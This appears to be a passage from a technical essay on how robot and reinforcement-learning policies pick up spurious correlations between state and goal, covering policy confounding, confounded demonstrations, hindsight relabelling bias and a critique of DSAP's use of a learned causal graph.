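In the supplier example, the goal reveals a feature of the state. A feature of the state can also reveal the goal, and the agent can fail to learn a feature even when it isn't correlated with the goal.

| What training shows | What the policy can ignore | Example | A test that exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal reveals a state feature | The state feature | The tray's colour predicts the block's shape | The same goal with a different shape |
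| The state reveals the goal | The goal | A scene with a cabinet always means "open the cabinet" | A different goal in the same scene |
| A feature never varies | That feature | Every block is a cube | A sphere |

Current vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, provide evidence for the top two rows. They mostly learn by copying human demonstrations rather than from rewards, but they can also learn to use one input instead of another. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a test that swaps the requested object with another and leaves the instruction unchanged. Five models then closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training, although a different object was now there.

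That result has two possible explanations. A model might associate the instruction with a place, or it might associate the whole scene with a place and ignore the instruction. To test which was right, the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene. A model that gets the place from the instruction should go to where that object stood in training, one that gets it from the scene should carry on with the original task, and one that uses the image properly should reach the object wherever it is now. Three models (OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA) returned to the place of the original task. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* calls this a scene shortcut, and uses "instruction shortcut" for the case in which the instruction overrides the image.

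Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain why a scene shortcut is easy to learn. People usually collect demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene, so the scene almost determines the instruction. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the image is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If a scene has two equally likely tasks, the right side is 1 bit. If one task accounts for 95% of the demonstrations, it falls to 0.29 bits. With only one task per scene it is zero, so the demonstrations contain no evidence that the action depends on the instruction.

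To measure the effect, Lian and colleagues trained a model on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, without giving it instructions, and compared it with a model that received them.

| Part of LIBERO | Tasks per scene | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | One | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | One | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | Several | 9.8% | 97.4% |

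These figures show that a model can do well without instructions when each scene has one task. They don't show that a model given instructions ignores them, and the 97.4% in the last row suggests that such a model uses them when it has to. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a more direct test, which kept the starting scene the same but gave the instruction for a different task that was possible in it. One of the policies ignored the new instruction when the layout of the objects had predicted the task in training.

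The best-known case in reinforcement learning is CoinRun, a platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

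When a feature never varies in training, as in the cube-to-sphere illustration, the agent has no rare mismatches to learn from. Even a reliable shape sensor doesn't help. The network may keep shape among its inputs, but no training example determines how it should respond to a sphere, so its response is arbitrary. In the supplier example, by contrast, the robot has already trained on many spheres and can lift them, so it only has to learn to choose the grip by shape.

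A feature can also look irrelevant because another part of the state predicts the same action in the training data. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book was stacked on top. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to accompany the horizontal pull. The trained robot often pulled horizontally against a white background even when there was a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in only 44% of attempts. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%, which is good evidence that the correlation had caused many of the failures.

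### When the agent creates the correlation itself

In all these examples, the correlation existed in the environment or the demonstrations before the agent learned anything. An agent can also create a correlation by settling into a routine. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023).

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end to reach. It gets +1 at the correct goal and −1 at the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. It sees its location throughout but the signal only at the start. Once it has learned a good route, it no longer has to remember the signal, because it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. From the first step onwards, it can tell the colour from its location, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

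The researchers then added ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. After slipping, an agent that relies on its location goes to the wrong goal, but an agent that remembers the signal can still reach the correct one.

A causal path shows where the correlation comes from:

location ← first action ← signal ← goal colour → reward.

The goal colour affects the reward directly, and it affects the location because the policy responds to the signal. If the agent chose its actions at random, there would be no arrow from the signal to the first action, and the colour could not be inferred from the location. The goal can also be inferred from the state here, since the signal indicates where the agent should go. An agent can therefore learn to ignore its goal even when the environment presents every goal equally often in the same scene.

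Suau and colleagues make this precise with two kinds of state representation. They call a representation Φ Markov if, for every state s and action a, Φ(s) is enough to predict the reward and the next description. This is essentially the bisimulation test. A Markov representation is minimal if removing any of its variables would break these conditions. In the T-Maze, the minimal Markov representation consists of the signal and the current location.

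A policy-Markov representation has to meet the same conditions, but only for the states that a particular policy π visits and the actions it takes there. For the best policy in the T-Maze, location alone is enough after the first step. An agent whose policy is never to move needs no variables at all, because its location and reward never change.

A policy π confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

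R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next description. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. On the right, do(Φ(s)) means setting the variables in the description to their values and considering every state that fits, whether or not the policy would ever reach it. In the T-Maze, an agent that follows its routine and arrives at the green goal always gets +1. If somebody places the agent at the green goal, the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the signal. With both signals equally likely, the average is zero.

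Their Theorem 1 shows that a policy confounds any policy-Markov representation that uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. Suppose it didn't. Then all states with the same representation would have the same rewards and transitions, including states the policy never visits. The representation would therefore be Markov with fewer variables than a minimal one, which is impossible by definition.

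The proof relies on the meaning of do() here, which compares visited states with all states that fit the description, regardless of why the policy never visits some of them. If the set of possible states includes spheres but training supplies only cubes, a representation that omits shape meets the definition, even though no change in the robot's behaviour would have produced a sphere. Suau and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting their claim to alternative routes that are possible in the original environment, and they call the problem out-of-trajectory generalisation. The distinction matters in practice because an agent can discover alternative routes by exploring, but not objects that are missing from the training environment.

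A habit can also make an irrelevant variable look useful. In another of their examples, an agent crosses a grid from a fixed start and can see both its location and the time. Once it always takes the same route, the time determines its location, so the agent can choose every move from the time alone. A minimal Markov representation would leave out the time, but a policy-Markov representation can keep it and drop the location, which the agent will need as soon as something delays it.

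### Experiments in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues tested these ideas in the T-Maze and two other small worlds, averaging the results over 10 random seeds. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near the start of a corridor and open a door at the end. The agent can't see whether it has the key, but in training it always has the key by the time it reaches the later cells. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent sees its full position but normally stays in the top row, so it can ignore which row it is in until a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

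They compared two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from experience collected with its current policy. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer of past experience, including data from earlier policies. In all three worlds, PPO's performance in the changed version rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN continued to perform optimally in both versions.

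That fall suggests that PPO learned to use the necessary variable and later stopped. The researchers checked this in the T-Maze by switching the colour of the signal in the agent's memory and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong influence near the end of the maze. By 100,000 steps, it mattered only at the start. This is stronger evidence than poor test scores because it shows directly that the agent had stopped using the signal near the end of the maze.

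The size of the replay buffer also mattered. A DQN agent with a buffer of 100,000 experiences handled the ice, while one that kept only the latest 10,000 got worse after its early exploration. A small buffer soon contains only experiences from the agent's recent routine, so the agent loses the examples in which location and signal did not match.

Adding randomness helped in the T-Maze and Diversion but not in Key2Door. In the T-Maze, PPO no longer deteriorated when the environment replaced its chosen action with a random one 20% of the time. DQN with the small buffer also did well there if it kept exploring with 10% of its actions.

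Figures from a later version of Key2Door suggest why. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how often an agent at the far end of the corridor has the key. An agent that moves at random has it 83% of the time, because it is likely to have passed the key on the way. One that makes the best move 90% of the time has it on 99.9% of its visits. Because there are only two directions, a good agent with 20% of its actions replaced by random ones still makes about 90% of its moves correctly, so it would hardly ever reach the door without the key.

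### Why PPO failed, and a correction

Suau also revised the explanation for PPO's failures. Algorithms like PPO make each sampled action more or less likely in proportion to a score. If the score is the expected reward Q, moving right at the end of the corridor scores 1 with the key and 0 without it. A score of 0 produces no change, so an agent that tries the door without the key learns nothing from its mistake.

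Subtracting the average value of all situations that share the agent's description gives a different score, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Suppose the description contains only the location. The following table gives the advantage of moving right at the end of the corridor.

| How often the policy makes the best move | Agent has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
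|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, visits without the key become rarer, but the effect of each one grows relative to that of a routine success, to over 150 times as much in the bottom row. Suau proves that the advantage always contains a factor of 1 − P, where P is the probability of that state and action given the description. Common experiences therefore count for less, which works against the correlation that the routine creates.

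PPO normally uses advantages, so it should have benefited from this in the original experiments. Suau argues that it didn't because most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch of data, which removes the effect. In the new experiments, PPO trained on advantages performed well in the changed versions of all three worlds, while PPO trained on Q did poorly. Rescaling the advantages made PPO fail again in Key2Door. The earlier contrast between PPO and DQN therefore came partly from an implementation detail, as well as from the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Still, using advantages can only magnify an experience that occurs at least occasionally.

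### Evidence from larger environments

Both studies used the same kind of small grid world, which the researchers designed to produce the problem. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments. Other researchers have found similar-looking failures in such environments, though their cause is harder to establish.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control simulated walking bodies, then made each agent take over in the middle of another agent's successful run. On a humanoid body, PPO agents failed from 81.6% of the positions that other PPO agents had reached, but from only 3.9% of the positions they had reached themselves. For SAC, an off-policy algorithm, the figures were 38.0% and 0.9%. On a four-legged body that rarely falls over, PPO agents failed only 3.5% of the time.

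Suau and colleagues count this as a simple form of policy confounding. The results fit that reading, since the only change was how the body reached its position. But Lan and colleagues also found that different agents hold the body in different postures and visit almost entirely separate sets of states. An agent that has dropped no variable may therefore still fail because it has never practised recovering from an unfamiliar posture. Distinguishing between these explanations would take something like the switched-signal test from the T-Maze.

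Atari games give clearer evidence that agents rely on the wrong feature. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that a trained agent which easily beat this opponent could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. Maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal its reliance on the opponent's paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the test to 15 games with changes mostly meant to make them easier, such as stopping all the cars on a road the player must cross. People's scores rose in 13 of the games. Trained agents' scores usually fell, and even the most robust of the standard algorithms lost more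 than half its performance in 10 games.

In Pong, however, the game's own program links the opponent's paddle to the ball, so even random actions by the agent would not break that link, although they broke the one in the T-Maze. This makes Pong the same kind of example as the white background and the supplier.

*Explore-Go* (2024) tested the effect of broader experience by having the agent explore at the start of every training episode, so it began its task from many more places. In a small demonstration, this kept the agent from relying on a link between the background colour and the best action. On Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, it improved generalisation in some games but not others.

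*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns a related problem, in which the policy that collects the data remembers more of the past than the learner can use. Earlier events that are hidden from the learner can then influence both the action and the reward. The paper reports that changing how much history the data-collecting policy used altered the agents' overall score by about 10%.

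## Is the link between state and goal confounding in the strict sense?

Wang and colleagues claim that the path s ← z → g → a biases what the agent learns. To remove the bias, they want to estimate P(a | do(s)), the probability of each action when somebody sets the state by intervention. They give two formulas for it:

P(a | do(s)) = Σ_z P(a | s, z) P(z)

P(a | do(s)) = Σ_g P(a | s, g) P(g).

They consider both sums infeasible to compute during training because z is hidden and the agent can't sample the goals it will meet later, so they use a learned causal graph as a proxy for z.

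*DSAP* defines a confounder of two variables as a cause of both, so z confounds s and g by assumption. A common cause alone does no harm. In Pearl's account, confounding is a problem when someone wants to know the effect of one variable on another and the recorded association differs from that effect. If confounding in this sense explains the failure with the sphere, the agent must need to learn some effect whose estimate is distorted by the path through z.

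### What adjusting for the goal would achieve

The policy receives g as an input, and holding g fixed blocks the path because the arrows run through it (z → g → a). Therefore

P(a | do(s), g) = P(a | s, g) = π(a | s, g).

The last expression is the policy itself. The investigator in Pearl's farming example had to estimate the effect of fumigants on oats because nobody knew it. An agent's designer determines how a depends on s and g, and can compute the policy's output for any input by running the network. Wang and colleagues also give a version of the formula that keeps g fixed and averages over other observed variables h. A policy that takes only s and g as input behaves the same for every value of h, so this averaging leaves it unchanged.

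If we leave g out, P(a | s) and P(a | do(s)) can differ. Take the robot in the supplier example that chooses its grip by the tray's colour. If colour and shape always match in training, every cube in the records has a red tray, so P(flat grip | cube) = 1. If somebody hands the robot cubes regardless of the order, half of the orders are for the blue tray, and

P(flat grip | do(cube)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

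The calculation for spheres also gives 0.5. This result is useful for diagnosis because it shows that shape has no effect on the robot's grip, but P(a | do(s)) would be a poor training target. An agent that followed it would average over goals and carry half the blocks to each tray, whichever order it was given. A designer who kept only the features that affect the action under do(s) would discard shape, which the robot needs.

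The agent doesn't know in advance how its action affects the result. A back-door path runs from the action to the result through the goal, the hidden variable and the state, but conditioning on s and g blocks it. If the agent collects its own data and chooses each action using only s and g, plus some random exploration, nothing else can influence both the action and the result. Wang and colleagues also treat the agent's actions as interventions and call the data it collects interventional.

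Their lifting example doesn't supply the missing bias either. With only cubes in training, the sum over z has a single term, and P(a | do(s)) equals P(a | s). (Their unusual definition of a back-door path makes no difference here, because this path has arrows into both s and a.)

### Missing combinations in the supplier example

The robot that chooses its grip by colour still fails once the suppliers change their habits. The reason is clearer if we list how often each combination of colour and shape occurs in training.

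| Orders in which colour and shape match | Red, cube | Blue, sphere | Red, sphere | Blue, cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With perfect matching, two of the four combinations never occur, so choosing by colour gives the same grip as choosing by shape on every recorded order. Adjustment can't help, because it also requires overlap. The robot can't find out how flat grips would do on red orders with mixed shapes unless it has tried a flat grip on a sphere destined for the red tray. Recording the supplier wouldn't help either, since each supplier sends only one combination.

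At 95%, the data distinguish the two rules, but only through 50 orders in every 1,000. As the earlier calculation showed, a small penalty for each feature is enough to make training favour colour alone. The failure comes from both the preference for simple rules and the shortage of counterexamples.

In this case the designer can correct the problem without using the hidden variable, by counting each mismatched order 10 times and each matched order about 0.53 times so that all four combinations carry equal weight. In the weighted data, the colour rule's success rate falls from 95% to 50%. With the same penalty of 0.06 per feature, the rule scores 0.44, against 0.88 for a policy that uses colour and shape. The weighting makes the estimates noisier, since 1,000 weighted orders carry about as much information as 190 balanced ones.

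Reweighting uses the same arithmetic as back-door adjustment, so Wang and colleagues have good reason to break the link between state and goal. But the policy's expected success needs correcting, not the probability of its actions.

### The best case for the DSAP diagram

DSAP computes its abstraction from the state and the causal graph, and uses the goal only afterwards, when the policy chooses an action. The encoder doesn't receive the goal, so it can't condition on it, and the path through the goal is open at that stage. Whether the encoder keeps a feature might then depend on which goals happened to accompany that feature in training.

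The supplier example can be changed to produce confounding in Pearl's sense. Suppose a model has to predict whether a grip will lift the block, but receives neither the block's shape nor the tray's colour. The robot used flat grips only on red orders, which were all cubes, so the records give P(lift | flat) = 1. If the robot used a flat grip on everything, it would lift only the cubes, and P(lift | do(flat)) = 0.5. The open back-door path is

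flat grip ← red tray ← supplier → cube → lift.

Confounding arises only if the model omits both colour and shape, because including either as an input blocks the path. With colour included, the model predicts that a flat grip lifts the block on every red order, and an intervention in the training population would confirm this. When the suppliers change their habits, the prediction is right only half the time. The model therefore transfers badly even though knowing the goal has removed the confounding.

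DSAP's own model of the environment takes all the recorded state variables as inputs, so the example applies to it only if shape isn't recorded.

Wang and colleagues could also point out that the claim that a path is blocked concerns exact probabilities, whereas a network learns from a limited sample. When two inputs nearly always vary together, the network has little evidence about which of them matters, even if it receives both. This is true, but the same estimation problem would arise if no hidden variable had caused the correlation. Finally, they say only that hidden confounders explain the generalisation gap "in part", and poor transfer for other reasons doesn't refute that.

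### Other explanations of the same failure

The simplest alternative to confounding is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. A robot trained on cubes has never had to respond to a sphere, which could explain its failure without any correlation in the training data. Wang and colleagues use the term "distributional shift" in their caption to the lifting example. If this explanation is right, the agent should do worse the less its training data resemble the test, whether or not state and goal were correlated.

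Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training can make an environment partly hidden even when the agent sees its full state. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, so looking through the windows is better unless it reads more than 95% of new maps correctly.

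The map contains the answer, but the training zoos leave several ways of reading it possible, and the robot can't tell which one is right. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a process in which every episode begins by drawing one environment at random from those compatible with the training data. The agent doesn't observe which one it is in. If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, a policy's average reward in this process equals its expected reward in testing:

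J(π in the combined process) = E[J(π in the true environment) | training data].

Good policies for such a process usually need memory. Suppose an agent has to name the item in a picture, guesses again after each mistake, and assigns a 60% probability to a shirt and 40% to a coat. An agent that always makes its best guess repeats "shirt" forever in the 40% of cases where the item is a coat. One that rules out "shirt" after a mistake makes 0.4 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, and makes about one wrong guess on average. In an experiment with pictures of clothing, a DQN agent repeated the same wrong label indefinitely. Agents that eliminated labels, or guessed at random after a mistake, performed equally well in training but better on new pictures.

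The researchers also trained four PPO policies on overlapping samples of game levels and penalised them for disagreeing with a combined policy. This method, LEEP, did better than ordinary PPO on new levels in three of the four Procgen games they tested and about equally well in the fourth, BigFish. With 50 training mazes instead of 200, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided the decline. Training and test levels came from the same distribution, so the gap between training and test performance could appear without any change in the link between state and goal. LEEP uses only four policies, which the researchers call a crude approximation of their theory, so the improvement supports the theory only indirectly.

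The question of what carries over from one population to another also has a formal theory. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, take the example of a treatment that researchers have tested on every age group in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older. Write w for age and put an asterisk on quantities that belong to New York. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, then

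P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | do(x), w) P*(w).

This formula gave the earlier estimate for the warehouse where nine in ten objects are heavy. Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill may differ between the cities because the people differ in age, or because New Yorkers of the same age learn languages sooner. If age accounts for the difference, the researchers have to adjust for it. If New Yorkers learn sooner, the average effect from Los Angeles applies unchanged. The recorded data can be identical in both cases.

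The tray's colour is a proxy for the block's shape in much the same way. Suppose the share of red orders rises from 50% to 80%. If the supplier of cubes has become busier, and each supplier still asks for its usual tray 95% of the time, the colour rule still succeeds on 95% of orders. If instead the suppliers remain equally busy but both now ask for the red tray 80% of the time, the rule succeeds on 50%. We need to know which mechanism changed to predict how well the rule will transfer.

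Pearl and Bareinboim mark these changes in a causal diagram with extra nodes called selection variables. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes them as unobserved factors that can cause differences between populations. DSAP's z fits this description better than that of a confounder, because shape is constant in training and takes a new value in testing, whereas a confounder varies within the data.

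These explanations predict gaps in different circumstances and suggest different remedies:

| Explanation | When to expect a gap | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| State and goal have a hidden common cause | They are linked in training and the link later breaks | Making state and goal independent in training |
| Covariate shift | Test inputs are rare or absent in training | Training data that resemble the test |
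| Implicit partial observability | Training leaves several environments possible, even if the test comes from the same distribution | Memory, or randomness that matches the agent's uncertainty |
| A mechanism differs between environments | The policy relies on that mechanism | Measuring the mechanism in the new environment |

To distinguish the common-cause explanation from covariate shift, researchers could train a robot only on cubes, draw the target positions independently of the starting scene, and test it on spheres. State and goal would then be independent in the training data, so if the robot still failed, a hidden common cause in that data could not be the reason. The lifting test in *DSAP* is close to this design.

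### Confounding between action and outcome

"Confounding" is the right word when an agent learns from the behaviour of someone who could see more than the agent can. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for agents that pursue goals. In one of its tasks, a short corridor runs beside a pool of lava and a longer route is safe. An expert sees the wind, moves forward in the corridor when the wind is favourable and waits when it isn't. The learner gets recordings of the expert but can't see the wind. Moving forward in the corridor never ends in the lava in these recordings, so the learner treats moving forward there as safe.

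A confounded Markov decision process describes such cases by adding a hidden variable U, which takes a new random value at every step. The expert's action depends on the state and U, and the next state depends on the state, the action and U:

a = f_A(s, u), s′ = f_S(s, a, u).

The back-door path is a ← U → s′. When the learner takes over, its policy replaces f_A and no longer responds to U. The recorded transition probability P(s′ | s, a) therefore differs from P(s′ | s, do(a)), which determines what happens to the learner. This can occur even when the goal and the environment stay the same. More recordings of the expert would repeat the error, but the learner would discover it by trying the corridor itself.

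The difference is large in another of their tasks, where a short cut crosses three swamp cells. Each cell is active 30% of the time and freezes anyone who enters it while it is active. An expert who enters only inactive cells always gets across, but a learner that can't tell when a cell is active gets across with probability 0.7³ = 0.343.

Suppose the learner knows only that the expert entered a cell on 70% of occasions, always safely, and waited on the other 30%. It has no record of what would have happened if the expert had entered on the occasions when it waited. In the worst case the expert would have frozen every time, and in the best case never, which gives

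0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 ≤ P(safe | do(enter)) ≤ 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.

The probability lies between 70% and 100%. These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, and they require no assumption about the hidden variable. In this example the true probability is 70%, the lower bound, because the expert waited only when the cell was active.

Huang and colleagues' method, Causal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (CauCRL), uses the same idea for whole journeys. Ordinary contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish the states that followed an action from unrelated states, and the network's score then indicates how likely the action is to lead to a goal. CauCRL first learns a model T(s, a, a′, s′) of what would have happened if the expert, who actually chose a′, had chosen a instead. When a and a′ are the same, the recordings supply the answer. When they differ, CauCRL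 pushes the model's predictions towards states from unsuccessful runs, such as the lava. Averaging over what the expert might have done gives the transition that the learner needs:

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_a′ T(s, a, a′, s′) P(a′ | s).

CauCRL then trains the scoring network on journeys simulated with this model. The researchers prove that the worst model compatible with the recordings gives a lower bound on the true chance of reaching the goal. CauCRL's learned model only approximates this worst case, so the network's scores aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds.

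| Task | Hidden hazard | Success with CauCRL | Success with ordinary contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy Corridor | Wind beside the lava | 91.9% | 51.3% |
| PointMaze | Three swamp cells | 100% | 34.7% |
| AntMaze | Falling rocks in two zones | 81.5% | 62.9% |

In PointMaze, ordinary contrastive learning never took the detour, and its success rate almost equals the 34.3% chance that a blind crossing of the swamp succeeds. In Windy Corridor, CauCRL took the safe route in every test, although that route takes about 39 steps instead of 13. These two results fit the confounding explanation closely. AntMaze is weaker evidence for the bounds because CauCRL also trained on forced crossings, in which the simulated ant had to go ahead when the expert would have waited. CauCRL could therefore observe the rocks' effects directly.

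Worst-case reasoning can also be too cautious. If a detour is always safe but an expert takes it only one time in ten, the basic bound guarantees a success rate of just 10% for choosing it, because the data don't show what would have happened the other nine times. CauCRL counters this with a smoothness assumption, which limits how much the results of similar actions can differ. How well this works depends on whether the assumption suits the task.

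Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied similar bounds to 12 Atari games. In their version of Pong, the demonstrator sees the whole screen while the learner can't see the opponent. The demonstrator tends to aim for the centre when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look better in the recordings than they are. Their method, Causal-DQN, assumes that each action the demonstrator didn't take would have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst next state. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 across the games, while an ordinary DQN trained on the same recordings averaged 0.10.

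Confounding can't be the whole reason for that difference. A third agent played the masked games itself, which removes the confounding, and averaged only 0.13. Li and colleagues stopped training after a million steps and report that this agent usually starts to improve after about three million. The missing part of the screen and the short training therefore also hurt the ordinary agents' performance.

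Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, describe the same mismatch between robots with different sensors. They note that hidden confounding is separate from whether the recordings cover enough actions. Either problem can occur without the other. The supplier example with perfect matching, for instance, has missing combinations but no distorted effect. The paper's method for learning from confounded recordings also needs coverage, because its convergence proof assumes that every combination of state and action has a positive probability.

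### Goals relabelled with hindsight

Hindsight experience replay, a common training technique, can also give goal-conditioned agents a misleading link between state and goal. When a robot aims for one place and ends up in another, the technique stores the attempt as if the place it reached had been its goal. Every attempt then contains a success, which helps when the robot rarely reaches the goals it is given. But chance can then influence both where the robot goes and which goal appears in the data.

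Suppose an action reaches goal g 10% of the time and otherwise leads somewhere else at random. In 1,000 attempts, the robot reaches g 100 times. Relabelling gives those 100 attempts the label g and the other 900 different labels. If the robot learns only from relabelled data, every attempt labelled g is a success, so an action that works 10% of the time appears to work every time.

In practice, the method keeps some of the original goals. If the robot aimed for g in all 1,000 attempts and the method keeps one original label in five, 200 attempts keep the label g, and 20 of those succeeded. Relabelling the other 800 adds 80 successes but no failures under the label g. The estimate is 100 out of 280, or 36%, which is still far too high.

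The action and chance both affect the place reached, and the relabelled goal is a copy of that place. Selecting attempts by their goal therefore opens a path between the action and chance. *Causality of GCRL* calls this selection bias and warns that it can lead an agent to learn from spurious associations. This bias does not require a hidden common cause of the action and the result.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that the bias can ruin a policy. They add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Hindsight replay overestimates the value of this action for every goal, because it counts each landing as a successful attempt to reach that state. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose this action every time. They also prove that the bias disappears if every goal is reachable from every state and the environment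 is deterministic, so that an action that led from one state to another once will always do so.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, calculate the size of the distortion. In simplified notation, with g as the relabelled goal,

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a).

Here P(g | s′) is the probability that the attempt receives the label g once the robot has reached s′. In the example, an attempt that reaches the goal always gets the label, and the average attempt gets it 10% of the time. The ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10, which turns the true probability of 10% into an apparent 100%. The method USHER gives each attempt a weight that cancels this ratio. The weights would be undefined wherever a label could never occur, so USHER also draws some goals at random from the whole set, which restores overlap.

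They also prove that hindsight replay has the right target whenever the relabelled goal matches the original, provided the goals form a continuous range and the network receives the two goals separately. With a continuous range, though, the two almost never match exactly. A network trained mostly on mismatched goals may still carry their bias over to the case where the two goals match.

In a simulation where a robot throws a ball and wind blows half the time, USHER succeeded in 75% of attempts and ordinary hindsight replay in 55%. On deterministic tasks with a robot arm, the two did equally well, as the theory predicts. A wheeled robot whose shortcut was sometimes blocked reached 6 of 10 goals with USHER and 4 of 10 without it, but that is too few attempts to tell much. The correction assumes that the state the agent sees includes everything relevant. The throwing task broke this assumption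 because the wind stayed the same for a whole attempt, but USHER still did better.

Relabelling can link state and goal even when chance plays no part. If a robot never touches a block, the block ends where it started, so the relabelled goal is the block's current position. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* points out that relabelling counts such attempts as great successes, although leaving the block alone is useful only when it is already in the right place.

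Some methods drop value estimates and copy whichever action most often preceded the goal in recorded data. Malenica and Murphy (2023) find in *Causality in Goal Conditioned RL* that this can produce poor policies under particular causal structures, and they consider unmeasured confounding a special danger in healthcare. The method can choose the worse action even without confounding. If one action reached the goal in 90 of 900 attempts and another in 50 of 100, the method copies the first because it preceded the goal more often, although the second is five times as likely to reach it.

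## Can a learned causal graph stand in for the hidden variable?

Back-door adjustment over the hidden variable z would require data on z, which the agent doesn't have. Wang and colleagues substitute something the agent can estimate, the transition graph of its environment, which they write as G. They argue that G depends on the goal, because a different goal object changes how the environment responds to actions. They therefore add the arrows g → G → s_ab to their diagram, where s_ab is the abstracted state, and adjust for G twice:

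P(s_ab | do(s)) = Σ_G P(s_ab | s, G) P(G)

P(a | do(s_ab)) = Σ_G P(a | s_ab, G) P(G).

P(G) is the probability of each graph G. The upper equation should give the abstracted state resulting from an intervention that sets the state, and the lower equation should give the action resulting from an intervention that sets the abstracted state.

### Learning the graph from transitions

To find the arrows of the transition graph, DSAP collects n transitions in a table X. With d state variables, each row has 2d + 1 numbers, for the state, the action and the next state. DSAP then searches for a matrix W, in which each entry gives the strength of one possible arrow, that minimises

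(1/2n)·‖X − XW‖² + λ·‖W‖₁ + α·h(W), where h(W) = Tr(exp(W∘W)) − (2d + 1).

The squared term measures the error in predicting each variable from a weighted sum of the variables. ‖W‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the weights, so the λ term removes weak arrows. Suppose one variable predicts another, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is positive. The best weight is then the correlation minus λ, or zero if the correlation is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 gives an arrow of weight 0.4, and a correlation of 0.08 gives no arrow.

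The penalty can remove an arrow that matters. Suppose the robot always pinches, and its grip slips on 10% of cubes and 80% of spheres. If half the blocks are spheres, the correlation between shape and slipping is 0.70. If one block in a thousand is a sphere, the correlation falls to 0.07, and the same penalty would delete the arrow from shape to slipping.

The function h penalises cycles. W∘W is W with every entry squared, and the trace of its exponential grows whenever a chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. For two variables that influence each other with weight 0.5, h is about 0.06, and deleting either arrow makes it zero. Without this term, every variable could predict itself with no error, which would reveal nothing about causes. But arrows that run only from one step to the next can't form a cycle, so the term matters only while W still has entries for other arrows, as a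 matrix with 2d + 1 rows and columns does. DSAP later reduces W to the d × (d + 1) entries that link the state and action to the next state.

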